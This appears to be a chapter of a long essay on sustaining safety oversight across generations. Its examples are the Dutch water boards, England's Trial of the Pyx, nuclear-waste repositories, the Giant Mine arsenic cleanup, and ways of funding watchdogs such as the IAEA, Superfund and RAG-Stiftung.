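For the most expensive work, local interest could not replace national money. The state built and paid for the dams, but at first it expected many boards to pay part of the cost of strengthening their own dikes. A 1963 bill offered them 75% subsidies, but most could not afford the rest. In 1960, the water tax on land was often 30 to 50% of the land's rental value, and in a few cases more than 100%. By the end of the 1960s, the government had raised the subsidy to 100%.

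The boards also merged, falling from about 800 in 1974 to 153 in 1988, 63 in 1999 and 24 in 2014. Zeeland had more than 300 before the flood and now has one. Larger boards could employ specialists and spread the cost of a sea dike over everyone behind it. House owners, businesses and eventually all residents began to pay, and they received seats on the boards. Mostert found that such changes usually went through when farmers and other established groups thought the changes would strengthen the boards, or were too weak to stop them.

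The study of New Deal agencies counted a merger as a death. By that measure, more than 99% of the Dutch water boards have died since 1953. Their duty passed to bodies better able to carry it out, and the country's flood defenses became much stronger over the same period.

Local interest has weakened in other ways. Turnout among residents in water board elections was usually only 20 to 25%, and most people did not know what a water board does. Low turnout is a risky way to judge a flood defense, though some scholars argued it was a good sign because it meant there were no big problems. Voters would have had no obvious problem to complain about in January 1953 either, just before the flood. In the 2008 elections, turnout exceeded 30% only in Zeeland, the province that the flood had hit hardest. This suggests that memory still mattered after 55 years, although other local differences could explain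 it. Turnout rose to about 44% in 2015, when the government held the vote on the same day as provincial elections.

Today the boards depend less on voters remembering a flood, because national law sets safety standards for the main dikes. In late 2016 parliament added new standards to the Water Act that limit the yearly chance of flooding for each stretch of dike. Dike managers must assess the dikes against these standards at least once every twelve years. In the 1940s politicians could ignore a report of weak dikes, but a weak dike now breaches a legal standard.

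Even with the law, repairs take decades. Havekes, Koster and colleagues (2017) write in *Water Governance*, a booklet from the boards' own association, that 1,500 kilometers of dikes will need strengthening by 2050. That is about 40% of the 3,600 kilometers of main flood defenses that the boards manage. Some stretches may remain below standard for three decades after parliament adopted the standard. The dikes were checked against stricter rules, so they had not necessarily become weaker, but people will still live for years with a known weakness.

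The sea has not flooded the Netherlands on a similar scale since 1953, but luck could explain that. Havekes and van Dam describe the 1953 storm surge as a once-in-a-century event, so there was about an even chance of going 70 years without another. The new dams, the higher dikes and the duty to measure them regularly are better evidence than the lack of floods.

### The Trial of the Pyx

England has tested its coins for longer than most water boards have existed. A medieval coin was supposed to be worth roughly as much as the metal in it, so its maker could profit by using slightly less gold or silver. The king, barons and merchants who supplied metal to the London Mint wanted proof that it was not cheating them. Stigler (1996), in *Statistics and the Question of Standards*, dates the resulting test to as early as 1150. It became known as the Trial of the Pyx, after the box in which the Mint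 set aside sample coins. Since the thirteenth century, a jury from outside the Mint has decided whether the coins pass. The jurors now come from the Goldsmiths' Company, a London guild.

The procedure was sophisticated for its time. Testing the purity of a coin destroyed it, so the testers could examine only a sample. In a description from 1280, two officials mix the coins thoroughly on a table before one of them takes handfuls from the middle of the heap. The testers then weighed many coins together, perhaps 100 at a time, which reduced the effect of weighing errors. They compared the coins' purity with that of a piece of gold they kept in a safe place. Nobody could make every coin exactly the same, so the rules allowed a small deviation, called the remedy. If the coins fell outside it, the Master of the Mint had to make up the difference, and some early documents included threats to the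 Master's life and limbs.

The trial is a good model in several ways. The Mint does not judge its own coins, the test recurs whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and a bad result has consequences. But for centuries the rule for identifying a bad result contained a serious mistake.

The testers set a remedy for one coin and multiplied it by the number of coins they weighed. If a single coin could be a quarter of a grain too light, 100 coins could be 25 grains too light. Their calculation did not account for random errors partly cancelling out. Because some coins are a little heavy and others a little light, the total for 100 coins is usually much closer to the standard than 100 times the error of one coin.

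Let σ be the standard deviation of a single coin's weight, a measure of how far coins typically stray from the average. If the coins' errors are independent, their variances add, so the total weight of *n* coins has variance *n*σ² and standard deviation σ√*n*. The typical error for 100 coins is therefore ten times that of one coin, but the rule allowed an error 100 times that of one coin.

Figures from 1848 show how much room this left. HistData's *Trial of the Pyx*, the documentation for a historical dataset, gives a remedy of 0.25625 grains for a gold sovereign, which weighed about 123 grains. The table applies the medieval rule to batches of different sizes, assuming that σ was half the remedy and that a dishonest Master removed the same amount of gold from every coin. The last column gives the most gold he could remove from each coin and still be about 99.9% sure of passing.

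| Coins weighed together | Shortfall allowed (grains) | Typical random error of the total (grains) | Safe cut per coin (grains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.256 | 0.128 | none |
| 100 | 25.6 | 1.28 | 0.218 |
| 10,000 | 2,562 | 12.8 | 0.252 |

In a test of one coin, cheating is risky because an ordinary random error could push a lightened coin past the limit. With 100 coins, the Master could safely take 85% of the remedy from each, and with 10,000 coins more than 98%. Under this rule a larger sample made cheating safer, when it should have made cheating easier to catch. By taking 0.218 grains from each coin, the Master would gain nearly 18 sovereigns' worth of metal for every 10,000 coins.

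If the testers had multiplied the remedy by √*n* instead, they would have allowed a batch of 100 coins to be only about 2.6 grains too light. A mint that cut 0.05 grains from each coin would then have failed about 97% of the time. An honest mint would also have failed occasionally, a serious problem when the penalty could be losing a limb. Doubling the limit would have reduced that risk and still allowed only a fifth of the shortfall the old rule permitted.

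This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the Mint's scales were badly adjusted, every coin in a batch might be light, and the total error would grow in proportion to *n*. But the trial was supposed to catch that kind of shared error.

The French mathematician Abraham de Moivre worked out the square-root rule around 1730, almost 600 years after the trial began. Isaac Newton had worked at the Mint for thirty years (Kean, *The Disappearing Spoon*) and died a few years before de Moivre published. How much the Mint took is unclear, and neither Stigler nor Wainer estimates the losses. Stigler says only that limited evidence suggests Masters gradually learned to make coins that were slightly light but still passed. Wainer (2007) describes another way to profit in *The Most Dangerous Equation*. Because a loose limit let the Mint produce too many heavy coins, someone there could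 pick them out, melt them down and recast them at the proper weight.

More honesty, more care or more frequent trials would not have fixed this, because the jury would still have applied the same rule. But the testers could have discovered the problem without de Moivre's mathematics. If they had made 50 batches of 100 coins under close supervision and recorded the total weight of each, they would have seen nearly all the totals fall within about three grains of the standard, and a limit of 25 grains would have looked far too generous. A record of only whether each batch passed would not show this.

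The trial also could not stop the king from changing the standard that juries checked coins against. From 1544, Henry VIII's government reduced the silver in English coins from more than 90% to about a third.

The Dutch boards and the coin trial show that a real safeguard can operate for centuries with a fault that someone could have corrected, though their survival doesn't prove that their designs made them last. Dutch engineers had already measured and recorded their problem, so they would have learned little from more inspections. They needed someone with the authority to make the inland polders pay. The Mint's problem would have cost almost nothing to fix, but each successful trial made it seem that nothing was wrong.

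## Deciding how much to leave to human watchfulness

The Dutch dikes and England's coin trial both depended on people, who left serious faults uncorrected for generations. A designer has to decide how much should depend on a safety body before working out how to fund or staff it. One option is passive safety, which protects without people watching or acting. Another is rolling stewardship, in which each generation guards the hazard and formally hands the duty to the next. A designer can also combine the two, for example by building strong barriers and having people inspect them for as long as possible.

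### The case for passive safety

Geological disposal of nuclear waste is the most ambitious attempt at passive safety. At Onkalo, a repository more than 400 meters underground in Finland, the plan is to seal spent fuel in copper canisters, pack clay around them and eventually fill in the tunnels. The clay swells when wet, which slows any water moving toward the canisters, and the bedrock slows anything that escapes. Once the tunnels are filled, nobody should need to pump, repair or guard anything. Unless someone dug into it, the repository could stay safe even if Finland's government collapsed.

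The US Environmental Protection Agency's general standards for radioactive waste repositories limit how far developers can rely on guards. Developers must estimate how much radioactivity could escape over 10,000 years. They should keep the site under active control for as long as practicable, but their estimate can't count on that control for more than 100 years after disposal. A design that needs guards in year 150 to be safe therefore doesn't meet the standards.

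The National Research Council's report on contaminated weapons sites gives reasons for this caution. The US Department of Energy expected to leave contamination at many of these sites and rely on measures such as monitoring and land-use restrictions. The committee thought such measures were fairly likely to fail at some point. It had found cases in which vigilance declined within a decade or less, so it doubted that even regular safety reviews would continue for a century. It therefore saw value in relying on fallible institutions as little as possible.

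Even if vigilance never faded, Congress could not make a binding promise to guard a site, because it can repeal its own laws or stop paying for them. In 1982 it passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act after long negotiations, and within ten years it had made two major changes, both through last-minute amendments with little debate. One abandoned the agreed process for choosing a second repository and made Yucca Mountain in Nevada the preferred site for the first. The other ended guaranteed federal funding for Nevada's own research on whether Yucca Mountain was suitable, so the state most affected by the plan lost a way to check the federal government's work.

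The land around a site changes too. Suburban Denver's population had grown fivefold since 1930, and the suburbs were spreading toward Rocky Flats, a contaminated weapons site that planners had once considered remote. The committee warned that developers and local officials could keep pressing to build on such land long after records of the contamination were lost.

A planner can apply this reasoning by assuming that the guards leave after, say, 50 years and estimating the harm that would follow. If that harm would be unacceptable, the remedy is to remove more of the contamination now or contain it better. The committee found that the institutional measures that had worked better over periods of up to 100 years tended to have steady resources for monitoring, effective public oversight and a suitable public use for the land, such as a nature reserve. But that evidence covers at most a third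 of the 300 years for which cesium needs guarding.

### When barriers fail

Passive safety replaces trust in future institutions with trust in present-day predictions, which can also be wrong. At three large US weapons sites once thought to be geologically simple, contaminants moved through the ground very differently than experts had expected. At one of these, the Nevada Test Site, a model predicted that contamination in one area would spread only a few hundred meters, but outside reviewers found the data too poor to establish even which way the groundwater flowed.

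Germany's Asse II mine shows what can happen when a prediction is wrong. Between 1967 and 1978, workers put about 126,000 drums of radioactive waste into this former salt mine. Groundwater has been seeping in since at least 1988, and in 2013 the German parliament passed a law requiring the operator to retrieve the waste if it can do so safely. Asse is weak evidence against a repository like Onkalo, because salt miners had already left Asse full of cavities. But people could discover the leak and plan a retrieval only because they still had access to the mine.

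Passive safety also begins only after a site closes, and Finland expects to spend about a century filling Onkalo. In February 2014, a drum burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in a New Mexico salt bed, and released radioactive material. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed the drum with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The salt could not protect workers from that mistake, though it may still isolate the waste for thousands of years. The plant, which had been open for 15 years, stopped accepting waste for almost three.

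### The case for continuing care

Supporters of rolling stewardship, such as the Canadian nuclear critic Gordon Edwards, want to keep waste where people can inspect, repackage and retrieve it. Each generation would train the next and pass on responsibility for the waste. Later generations could then correct mistakes and use better technology. Sealing waste can remove those options. For example, the National Research Council committee noted that pouring grout into a nearly empty waste tank would stabilize the remaining waste, but might prevent anyone from removing it later with better tools.

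One objection to rolling stewardship is that it burdens people who never agreed to it and may be too poor, or too busy fighting a war, to carry it out. The duty is also hard to hand over. In the late 1990s Congress transferred a group of contaminated sites from the Department of Energy to the Army Corps of Engineers for cleanup. The department was to take each site back two years after the Corps finished and guard whatever contamination remained, although it had little say in how much the Corps left.

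Whether to keep waste accessible depends on how much access raises the chance of a barrier failure and how much of the time an institution is vigilant. Suppose that keeping a site open instead of sealing it multiplies the yearly chance of a failure by *k*, because shafts let in water and people. Every failure at the sealed site causes harm because nobody is watching. At the open site, a vigilant institution repairs failures in time, so only those that happen during a lapse cause harm. If the institution is vigilant for a share *v* of the time, the open site has *k*(1 − *v*) times as many harmful failures as the sealed one. Access therefore reduces harm only if *k* is less than 1/(1 − *v*).

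An institution that is vigilant 75% of the time can justify keeping the site open if access makes barrier failures less than four times as likely. If it is vigilant 97% of the time, the limit is about 30 times. But if the hazard lasts for 1,000 years, an institution that watches perfectly for 100 years and then disappears is vigilant for only 10% of that time, so access is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of failure by less than about 11%.

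This suggests keeping the waste accessible while the institution is strong and sealing it before the institution fades. France has adopted a version of this. A 2016 law requires its planned deep repository to remain reversible for at least a century, so that later generations can change the plan or retrieve waste. But someone still has to close the site, and an institution in decline might put off the expense every year, leaving the shafts open with nobody watching them. A designer who chooses this approach should make sealing the default and require any generation that wants to delay it to make a fresh decision and show that it can still keep watch.

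### Arsenic at the Giant Mine

Canada faces these choices at the Giant Mine, a former gold mine on the edge of Yellowknife in the Northwest Territories. Roasting the ore to extract gold produced arsenic trioxide, a highly poisonous dust that dissolves in water. The Giant Mine Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that 237,000 tonnes of it are stored in underground chambers. Arsenic is an element and does not decay, so the dust will be as toxic in 10,000 years as it is today. The mine's last owner went bankrupt in 1999, according to the Canadian Mining Journal, and the federal and territorial governments now run the cleanup.

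The cleanup team considered 56 options between 2001 and 2003 and chose to freeze the dust in place, according to the Government of the Northwest Territories' *Giant Mine Remediation Project* page. The design uses 800 thermosyphons, the local news site My True North Now reported in *"No end date" for Giant Mine's new water treatment plan*. These sealed tubes carry heat out of the ground without electricity whenever the air is colder. Under its *Giant Mine Closure and Reclamation Plan*, Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada, the federal department in charge, intends to keep the frozen zone at −5°C or colder all year. The work began in 2021 and should last until at least 2038, at a cost of C$4.38 billion, according to Twa (2026) in *Giant Mine remediation team agrees employment targets 'unrealistic'*.

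The freezing is therefore largely passive, but people will still have to check the temperatures and replace worn-out tubes. They will also have to keep pumping water out of the mine to hold the water level below the chambers, and treat the pumped water indefinitely.

In 2003 the federal department recommended freezing as a permanent solution. Ten years later, an environmental assessment approved it only as an interim measure, under rolling stewardship for at most 100 years, with reviews every 20 years and research into something better. A 2015 agreement created the oversight board, which monitors the cleanup and manages the research. The federal and territorial governments each appoint one of its six members. The others come from the Yellowknives Dene First Nation, the North Slave Métis Alliance, the City of Yellowknife and Alternatives North, a local advocacy group. Once appointed, members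 act independently.

The board can notice problems but has had trouble getting anyone to fix them. It has made 88 recommendations since 2016, which it acknowledges have not had the desired effect. The largest delay has been to the Perpetual Care Plan, which is supposed to tell future caretakers how to run the site. The 2015 agreement required a first draft by June 2020, but drafting began only in the fall of 2024. According to the board, the cleanup team stated or implied at least twice that it saw no need for a plan until the cleanup was finished.

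The Government of the Northwest Territories' *Perpetual Care Plan* page now gives late 2027 as the expected date for Version 1. The plan, which the page compares to an owner's manual, covers topics including who will govern the site, long-term funding, records, emergencies and climate change. Version 1 will list the decisions that remain on these topics and set a schedule for making them. The team held its first public session on the plan in June 2026.

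Meanwhile, the cleanup team has closed off the underground workings, though it plans a new entrance, and filled the space above the dust with cement paste. It also intends to put contaminated soil in an old chamber, Chamber 15, and the department's newsletter, *What's happening at Giant Mine?* (2026), lists a C$41.9 million contract that includes this work. In Cabin Radio's *Oversight board says Giant Mine is putting more waste underground*, the board's chair called this a bad idea because it would make a permanent solution harder. The board is also concerned about a 1998 assessment that found three faults through which spring meltwater might flow into the chamber, and it has been trying to find out whether anyone acted on the assessment's recommendations.

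Each of these steps may be a sensible way to contain arsenic, but together they make it harder for later generations to choose something else. The board worries that the team has slipped into treating the freezing as permanent. Officials still call it temporary, but a temporary measure can become permanent without anyone deciding it should if each year's work makes the alternative more expensive.

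A promising alternative is to turn the dust into glass, which released very little arsenic in laboratory tests with running water. Outdoor tests in northern weather were due to start in the fall of 2026. Cement did much worse. Researchers tried hundreds of recipes, but the cement crumbled or leaked too much arsenic. Even if the glass works, someone will have to get the dust out of the ground safely, and the team doubts that anyone could extract all of it, so the site might still need some care. Progress may be slow because the board's research budget is only C$300,000 a year, about a nine-hundredth of what the project spent in 2024–25.

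### The will and the capacity to keep a commitment

If a hazard like this needs care for a century or more, the question becomes what would keep an institution faithful to the job. LaPorte and Keller sorted the conditions for institutional constancy into two groups. The first concerns the will to keep a commitment:

- a formal goal of holding to the spirit of the original agreement
- senior leaders who strongly and publicly support that goal
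- norms within the organization that pass the commitment on to new staff
- pressure from regulators and public watchdogs outside it

The second group concerns the capacity to carry the commitment out:

- the technical and administrative skill to do the work, with rewards for those who do it
- resources for passing knowledge from one generation of staff to the next
- analysis of how present decisions will affect the future
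- the ability to detect early signs of failure and make repairs

The Giant Mine meets some of these conditions much better than others. It has a formal agreement, an outside watchdog and a large, technically skilled cleanup team. The board's complaints suggest that the commitment to a permanent solution is weaker inside the team. The delay in the care plan leaves gaps in the second group of conditions, since the plan is supposed to cover both knowledge transfer and the analysis of possible futures.

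LaPorte and Keller admitted that there was little evidence on how to secure either the will or the capacity. Their conditions are reasonable, but nobody has shown that an organization meeting six of them stays constant longer than one meeting three. The list is useful for finding weaknesses, such as a site having no way to train its next generation of staff. It is less useful for predicting success, because a site that meets every condition could still fail.

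### Questions that decide the choice

How much to leave to people depends mainly on the hazard. The table compares three hazards on the points that matter most.

| Question | Spent fuel in a sealed repository | Arsenic at the Giant Mine | Flooding in the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people isolate the hazard? | Probably, in stable rock | Only partly, because water keeps entering the mine | No, because millions live behind the dikes |
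| Does it decay or grow? | It decays, though some of it very slowly | It stays the same | It grows as the land sinks and the sea rises |
| Is failure reversible? | Only with great difficulty | Hardly, once arsenic spreads through the lake | People can drain the land, but many may have died |
| How fast must someone respond? | Probably over years or longer | Probably over years for a thaw, sooner for failed pumps | Within hours in a storm, over years for a weak dike |
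| Would a lapse be visible? | Not without instruments | Only if someone checks temperatures and water | Not until a storm, unless someone inspects the dikes |

Passive safety suits hazards that people can isolate and that become less dangerous with time, because a good barrier needs to last only until the danger has passed. If a hazard grows, as flooding does in the Netherlands, any fixed barrier will eventually be too weak, so people have to keep strengthening it.

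Rolling stewardship is more reasonable when failure is slow and reversible, because quick repair can make up for lapses. If failure is fast or irreversible, the designer should build barriers that work even when nobody is paying attention. Where that isn't possible, as with a storm surge, people need to have authority and equipment beforehand.

Visibility matters most when the other answers leave people in charge. Sensors at the Giant Mine can detect a thaw or rising water if someone reads them, but they can't detect that the search for a permanent solution has stopped. The 20-year reviews are meant to catch this, but the National Research Council committee was skeptical of such reviews because the government had a poor record with the five-year reviews required at contaminated US sites. An outside body should therefore be able to start a review if the people running the site miss the date.

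## Paying for vigilance across generations

Somebody has to pay for inspections, reviews and repairs every year, including the many years when inspectors and reviewers find nothing wrong. A legislature can vote the money each year or set aside the proceeds of a particular tax, called an earmarked levy. A founder can provide an endowment, a fund whose investment returns cover the costs. Or the companies that create the danger can pay, through fees to a regulator or premiums to an insurer that inspects them.

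| Method | Who can cut the money | How it fails | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | The legislature, or member states that pay late | Prices and duties outgrow the budget | Spending per site falls |
| Earmarked levy | The legislature, by letting the tax lapse or not releasing the money | Income stops, or piles up unspent | The fund lives off its balance, or the balance grows while work stalls |
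| Endowment | Trustees, or a government that changes the fund's rules | Losses or rising costs outrun the returns | The fund covers fewer years of costs than before |
| Industry fees or insurance | Companies that close, or insurers that withdraw | The payers disappear before the danger does | Fewer payers, narrower coverage or fewer inspections |

### How a frozen budget shrinks

A yearly budget vote lets politicians ask whether a safety body spends its money well, but it also lets them spend the money on something else. Political pressure had kept funding for cleaning up US weapons sites fairly steady, especially in influential states, but the National Research Council didn't think planners could count on that over the long term.

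A budget can also shrink without anyone voting to cut it. If it stays fixed in cash while prices rise at rate *i*, its purchasing power after *t* years is 1/(1 + *i*)^*t* of what it was. At 2.5% inflation, purchasing power falls by about 2.4% in the first year, which is unlikely to cause a protest, and by half in about 28 years. If the number of sites to inspect also grows at rate *g*, the real amount available per site falls to 1/[(1 + *i*)(1 + *g*)]^*t* of its original value. The table uses 2.5% inflation.

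| Budget rule | Growth in sites | Real spending per site after 10 years | After 30 years | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with inflation | 2% a year | 82% | 55% | 35 years |
| Fixed in cash | None | 78% | 48% | 28 years |
| Fixed in cash | 2% a year | 64% | 26% | 16 years |

Some kinds of spending disappear much sooner. Suppose a body has a fixed cash budget, spends 80% of it on salaries, keeps all its staff and raises their pay with inflation. Salaries would take up the whole budget in about nine years. After only five, the body would have less than half of its original money for travel, instruments and training. It would still employ all its inspectors but couldn't afford to send many of them to the sites. A rise in the share spent on salaries can therefore be a sign of the problem years before any layoffs.

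### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons, work known as safeguards. Its member states pay for most of this through yearly dues. Carlson and Tilemann (2026) report in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* that a group of large, mostly Western contributors began imposing "zero real growth" on United Nations bodies in the 1980s, which let budgets rise only with inflation. This later became "zero nominal growth", under which budgets do not rise even with inflation.

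The policy had exceptions. In *Alternate Funding Sources for the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Toomey, Wyse and colleagues (2012) report a one-time increase of 10% in 2003, phased in over four years. They calculate that the budget had grown by an average of 1.62% a year since 1982, but that real growth in the later years was close to zero.

Demand grew faster. In a 2010 study, Toomey and others estimated that the agency would need 5% real growth a year to carry out its existing safeguards duties, even if nuclear energy expanded slowly. At that rate, a budget with no real growth would cover less than half of the agency's needs after 15 years. The agency was still making thousands of checks in 2025, so either the estimate was too high or the agency found cheaper ways to work.

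NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports more than 3,000 field checks that year at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards were still increasing. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 checks, along with nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals.

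If the number of facilities grows but the number of visits stays the same, each facility gets fewer visits on average. Fewer visits don't prove that vigilance has declined, because cameras and satellite images can replace some visits, and the bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 forced inspectors to leave the country.

The spending that the agency put off provides better evidence of harm. Findlay (2016), in *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, accepts that tight budgets kept the agency compact and made it set priorities, but finds that over the long term they seriously affected its infrastructure, its staffing and its ability to adopt modern tools. For example, the agency delayed investing in the laboratory that analyzes safeguards samples and then had to raise donations to modernize it. The agency also had no reserve for crises, so in an emergency it had to take money from routine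 work or ask its members for more.

Donations can pay for new instruments, but the trade publication WTTL reports that the agency's policy is not to use them for inspectors' salaries. The regular budget therefore limits the number of inspectors. The policy is sensible because inspectors who owed their jobs to one country might hesitate to report on it. In 1998 GAO, the US Congress's auditor, urged the State Department to reconsider its support for zero real growth in the agency's budget. The department did, but the government decided not to make an exception for the agency.

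The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) proposed a budget for 2026 and 2027 that only kept up with inflation, but its members agreed to a cash freeze instead. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, the same as in 2025, and puts the reduction in real terms at 3.8% a year, or €51 million over the two years. The loss compounds, from about €17 million in the first year to €34 million in the second. The agency found €4.4 million in savings over the same period, less than a tenth of the reduction. It also listed €159.4 million of operational work for 2026 that the regular budget did not cover.

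Members then have to pay what they agreed to. The United States and China are due to pay 45% of the budget between them, and Carlson and Tilemann write that both have increasingly paid late. European Union diplomats warned in a June statement, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August and that more than half of its members had not paid. The crisis continued into September. The only penalty is that a country loses its voting rights once it is more than two years behind, so a government can pay a year late without consequences.

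The world's chemical weapons watchdog has the same weakness. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The watchdog warned that it might have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria. For bodies like these, the approved budget is a poor guide to how much they can do. Tracking when members pay and how many weeks the cash on hand would last gives earlier warning of a shortfall.

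### Taxes that lapsed and a fee that piled up

An earmarked levy is supposed to keep safety money out of the yearly competition with schools and roads. The Dutch water boards had a strong version, since they set and collected their own taxes. Two American levies were weaker because Congress kept control of them.

In 1980 Congress created Superfund, a program to clean up the country's worst toxic waste sites. Taxes on crude oil and chemicals, and later on corporate income, helped pay for cleanup where the government could not make a polluter pay. Congress let the taxes expire at the end of 1995. The program spent its remaining balance by 2003 and then relied mainly on general tax revenue.

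Adjusted for inflation, yearly funding fell from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013. The number of sites where the government finished building the cleanup works fell from 85 to 14. Many of the remaining sites were larger and more complicated, so lack of money was probably not the only reason.

Congress restored the chemical taxes in 2022 and the oil tax in 2023. The oil tax now rises with inflation and has no end date, but the chemical taxes are due to expire again at the end of 2031. In the first lapse, the balance took about eight years to run out. The loss of income was obvious on the first day of 1996, but anyone watching only the balance or the pace of cleanup would have noticed the problem late.

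From 1983, American utilities paid a tenth of a cent into the Nuclear Waste Fund for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, and in return the government was to dispose of their spent fuel. The fee eventually brought in about $750 million a year. Congress never raised the rate, so inflation had cut the fee's value by more than half by 2014.

But the fund's main problem was getting money out. Congress had to approve all spending from it, and under federal budget rules this spending competed with other programs for a limited total. The fees also made the government's deficit look smaller. Politicians therefore had reason to keep collecting the fees without spending them.

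After the Obama administration abandoned the planned repository at Yucca Mountain, state regulators and utilities challenged the fee in court. The Department of Energy could no longer say what disposal would cost, and estimated that the fund might end up with anything from a $2 trillion deficit to a $4.9 trillion surplus. In November 2013 a federal appeals court called this range useless and ordered the department to propose a fee of zero, which took effect in May 2014.

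Interest then raised the balance above $40 billion, but there is still no repository to spend it on. Taxpayers have also paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages, from a separate account, because the government failed to collect the utilities' spent fuel. The fund holds government bonds, so the government has already borrowed the $40 billion and spent it on other things. To build a repository with it, a future Congress would have to raise taxes, borrow or cut other spending.

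A more durable levy would have no expiry date and a rate that rises with inflation, and it would fund basic monitoring automatically unless Congress voted to stop it. Congress could still repeal such a law, but it would have to do so openly, whereas Superfund's taxes expired because Congress did not renew them.

### What an endowment has to earn

An endowment goes further by handing over the money at the start. The fund has to be large enough for its returns to cover costs that may keep rising. Let *F* be the size of the fund, *C* the cost in the first year, *r* the yearly return after inflation and *g* the yearly growth in costs after inflation. During the year the fund earns *rF* and pays out *C*. To keep pace with future costs, it must also grow by *gF*. So *rF* − *C* = *gF*, which gives

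*F* = *C* / (*r* − *g*)

To pay for vigilance forever, a fund needs 5 billion if the first year costs 100 million, costs then grow 1% a year and the fund earns 3% a year. If it earns only 2%, it needs 10 billion. If the growth rate of costs matches the return, no finite fund can pay them forever.

Promising to pay for only 300 years, about as long as cesium needs guarding, hardly reduces the bill. With a 3% return and 1% cost growth, the fund would still need 99.7% of the 5 billion required to pay forever, because little money has to be set aside today for costs in the distant future. The time limit does help if costs grow as fast as returns, since 300 years would then take nearly 30 billion, while no finite fund could pay forever.

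An endowment can be failing for decades while it pays every bill. Suppose the 5 billion fund loses 20% of its value soon after it starts, and then earns 3% a year as planned. It would run out after about 82 years, and until then its trustees could truthfully report that they had met every payment. They could see the problem in the ratio of the fund to the next year's cost, which would drop from 50 to 40 after the loss and then keep falling.

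Germany has tried this method on a large scale. It stopped mining hard coal in 2018, but somebody has to pump water out of the old mines and manage the sunken land above them indefinitely. RAG-Stiftung, a foundation set up in 2007, pays for this work, mostly out of income from a large stake in the chemical company Evonik and from other investments. In 2025 it paid €309 million for these permanent tasks and took in €634 million in cash, according to RAG-Stiftung's *EUR 2 Billion for Perpetual Obligations* (2026). Its assets fell from €17 billion to €15.9 billion that year, mainly because its investments lost value, then recovered to about €16.5 billion by April 2026.

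By this formula, RAG-Stiftung's fund may be too small, even though it earns twice the yearly cost. The forecasts in the foundation's *Annual Financial Statements 2025* imply payments of about €366 million in 2026. For the distant future, the foundation assumes 3.42% interest and 2% inflation, which leaves a real return of 1.42%. If costs rise only with inflation, it needs €366 million divided by 0.0142, or about €26 billion. That is €10 billion more than it had at the end of 2025. If costs rose half a percentage point faster than inflation, it would need about €40 billion.

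With €15.9 billion, the foundation has to earn about 2.3% a year above inflation. A mixed portfolio may well manage that, though nobody can guarantee it for centuries. The foundation estimates its total obligations at €31.4 billion, partly because it uses interest rates close to inflation for the first 50 years. It expects its income to cover the payments.

The foundation also depends heavily on one company. It owns about 46% of Evonik, so each €1 change in the share price changes the value of its assets by about €213.5 million. It plans to sell more of the shares to reduce this risk. If its assets prove too small, two German states have promised to pay, with the federal government covering a third. The endowment means the pumps no longer rely on the yearly budget, but if it falls short, they would still depend on future politicians keeping that promise.

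Toomey and colleagues recommended an endowment for the IAEA too, independent of the agency's internal politics and started with private and corporate donations. Findlay also suggested an endowment, plus an emergency fund that would keep the yearly surpluses the agency now returns to its members. Neither proposal could easily replace members' dues. The agency budgeted €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026. To cover that permanently, an endowment would need about €8.6 billion, or 19 times the agency's regular budget, if its returns exceeded cost growth by two percentage points. An endowment is more realistic for smaller needs, such as a crisis reserve or replacing laboratory equipment.

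### Fees and insurance

Making the industry pay seems fair, but it works only while the industry is healthy. Suppose a regulator costs 100 million a year and 50 plants share the bill. If half the plants close, the rest must pay twice as much or the regulator must shrink, even though the closed plants may still hold dangerous waste. A regulator funded by fees may also struggle to stand up to the companies that pay them. For a long-lived hazard, it is safest to collect the money while the companies still exist and put it in a fund that will outlast them.

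Insurers have a financial motive to stay vigilant. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American company founded in 1866, insures boilers and inspects them. Because it has to pay for the damage when an insured boiler explodes, it has reason to keep inspecting even after many years without an explosion.

That motive has limits. Most policies last only a year or so, and insurers can drop a risk that starts to look worse. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many stopped covering terrorism, and Congress had to provide a federal backstop. US law also caps the nuclear industry's liability for a single accident at around $16 billion, so insurers gain nothing from preventing damage beyond that. Insurance works even less well for slow leaks, since an insurer may have closed long before anyone discovers the harm. It therefore suits buried waste much less than boilers, which fail often enough for insurers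 to learn the odds.

### Guaranteed money and scrutiny

A safety body that is sure of its funding may stop doing the work it is funded to do. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that endowments had weakened university teachers' reasons to work hard, and wrote that most of Oxford's professors had "given up altogether even the pretence of teaching". He preferred to have teachers depend at least partly on fees from their students. But students notice when a lecturer doesn't turn up, while people who live near a waste site can't easily tell whether anyone has checked the wells.

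People may also want to use a secure fund for other purposes. In 2025 RAG-Stiftung spent €35 million on education, science and culture, about a ninth of what it paid for the mines' permanent costs. Its founding purposes include such grants, so this isn't drift. But its trustees include the premiers of two former coal states and the mayor of Essen, whose voters are more likely to notice a new school project than a working pump. It would be worrying if the grants kept growing while the fund covered fewer years of pumping.

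The objection is weaker because yearly budgets do little to reward vigilance. The White House budget office once gave the IAEA a perfect score for value for money, but the limits on its budget continued. NASA had to justify the shuttle program's funding every year, and the cuts fell on safety staff during a long run of successful flights. Legislators can see what a safety body costs much more easily than how alert it is, so the threat of a cut does little to keep it alert.

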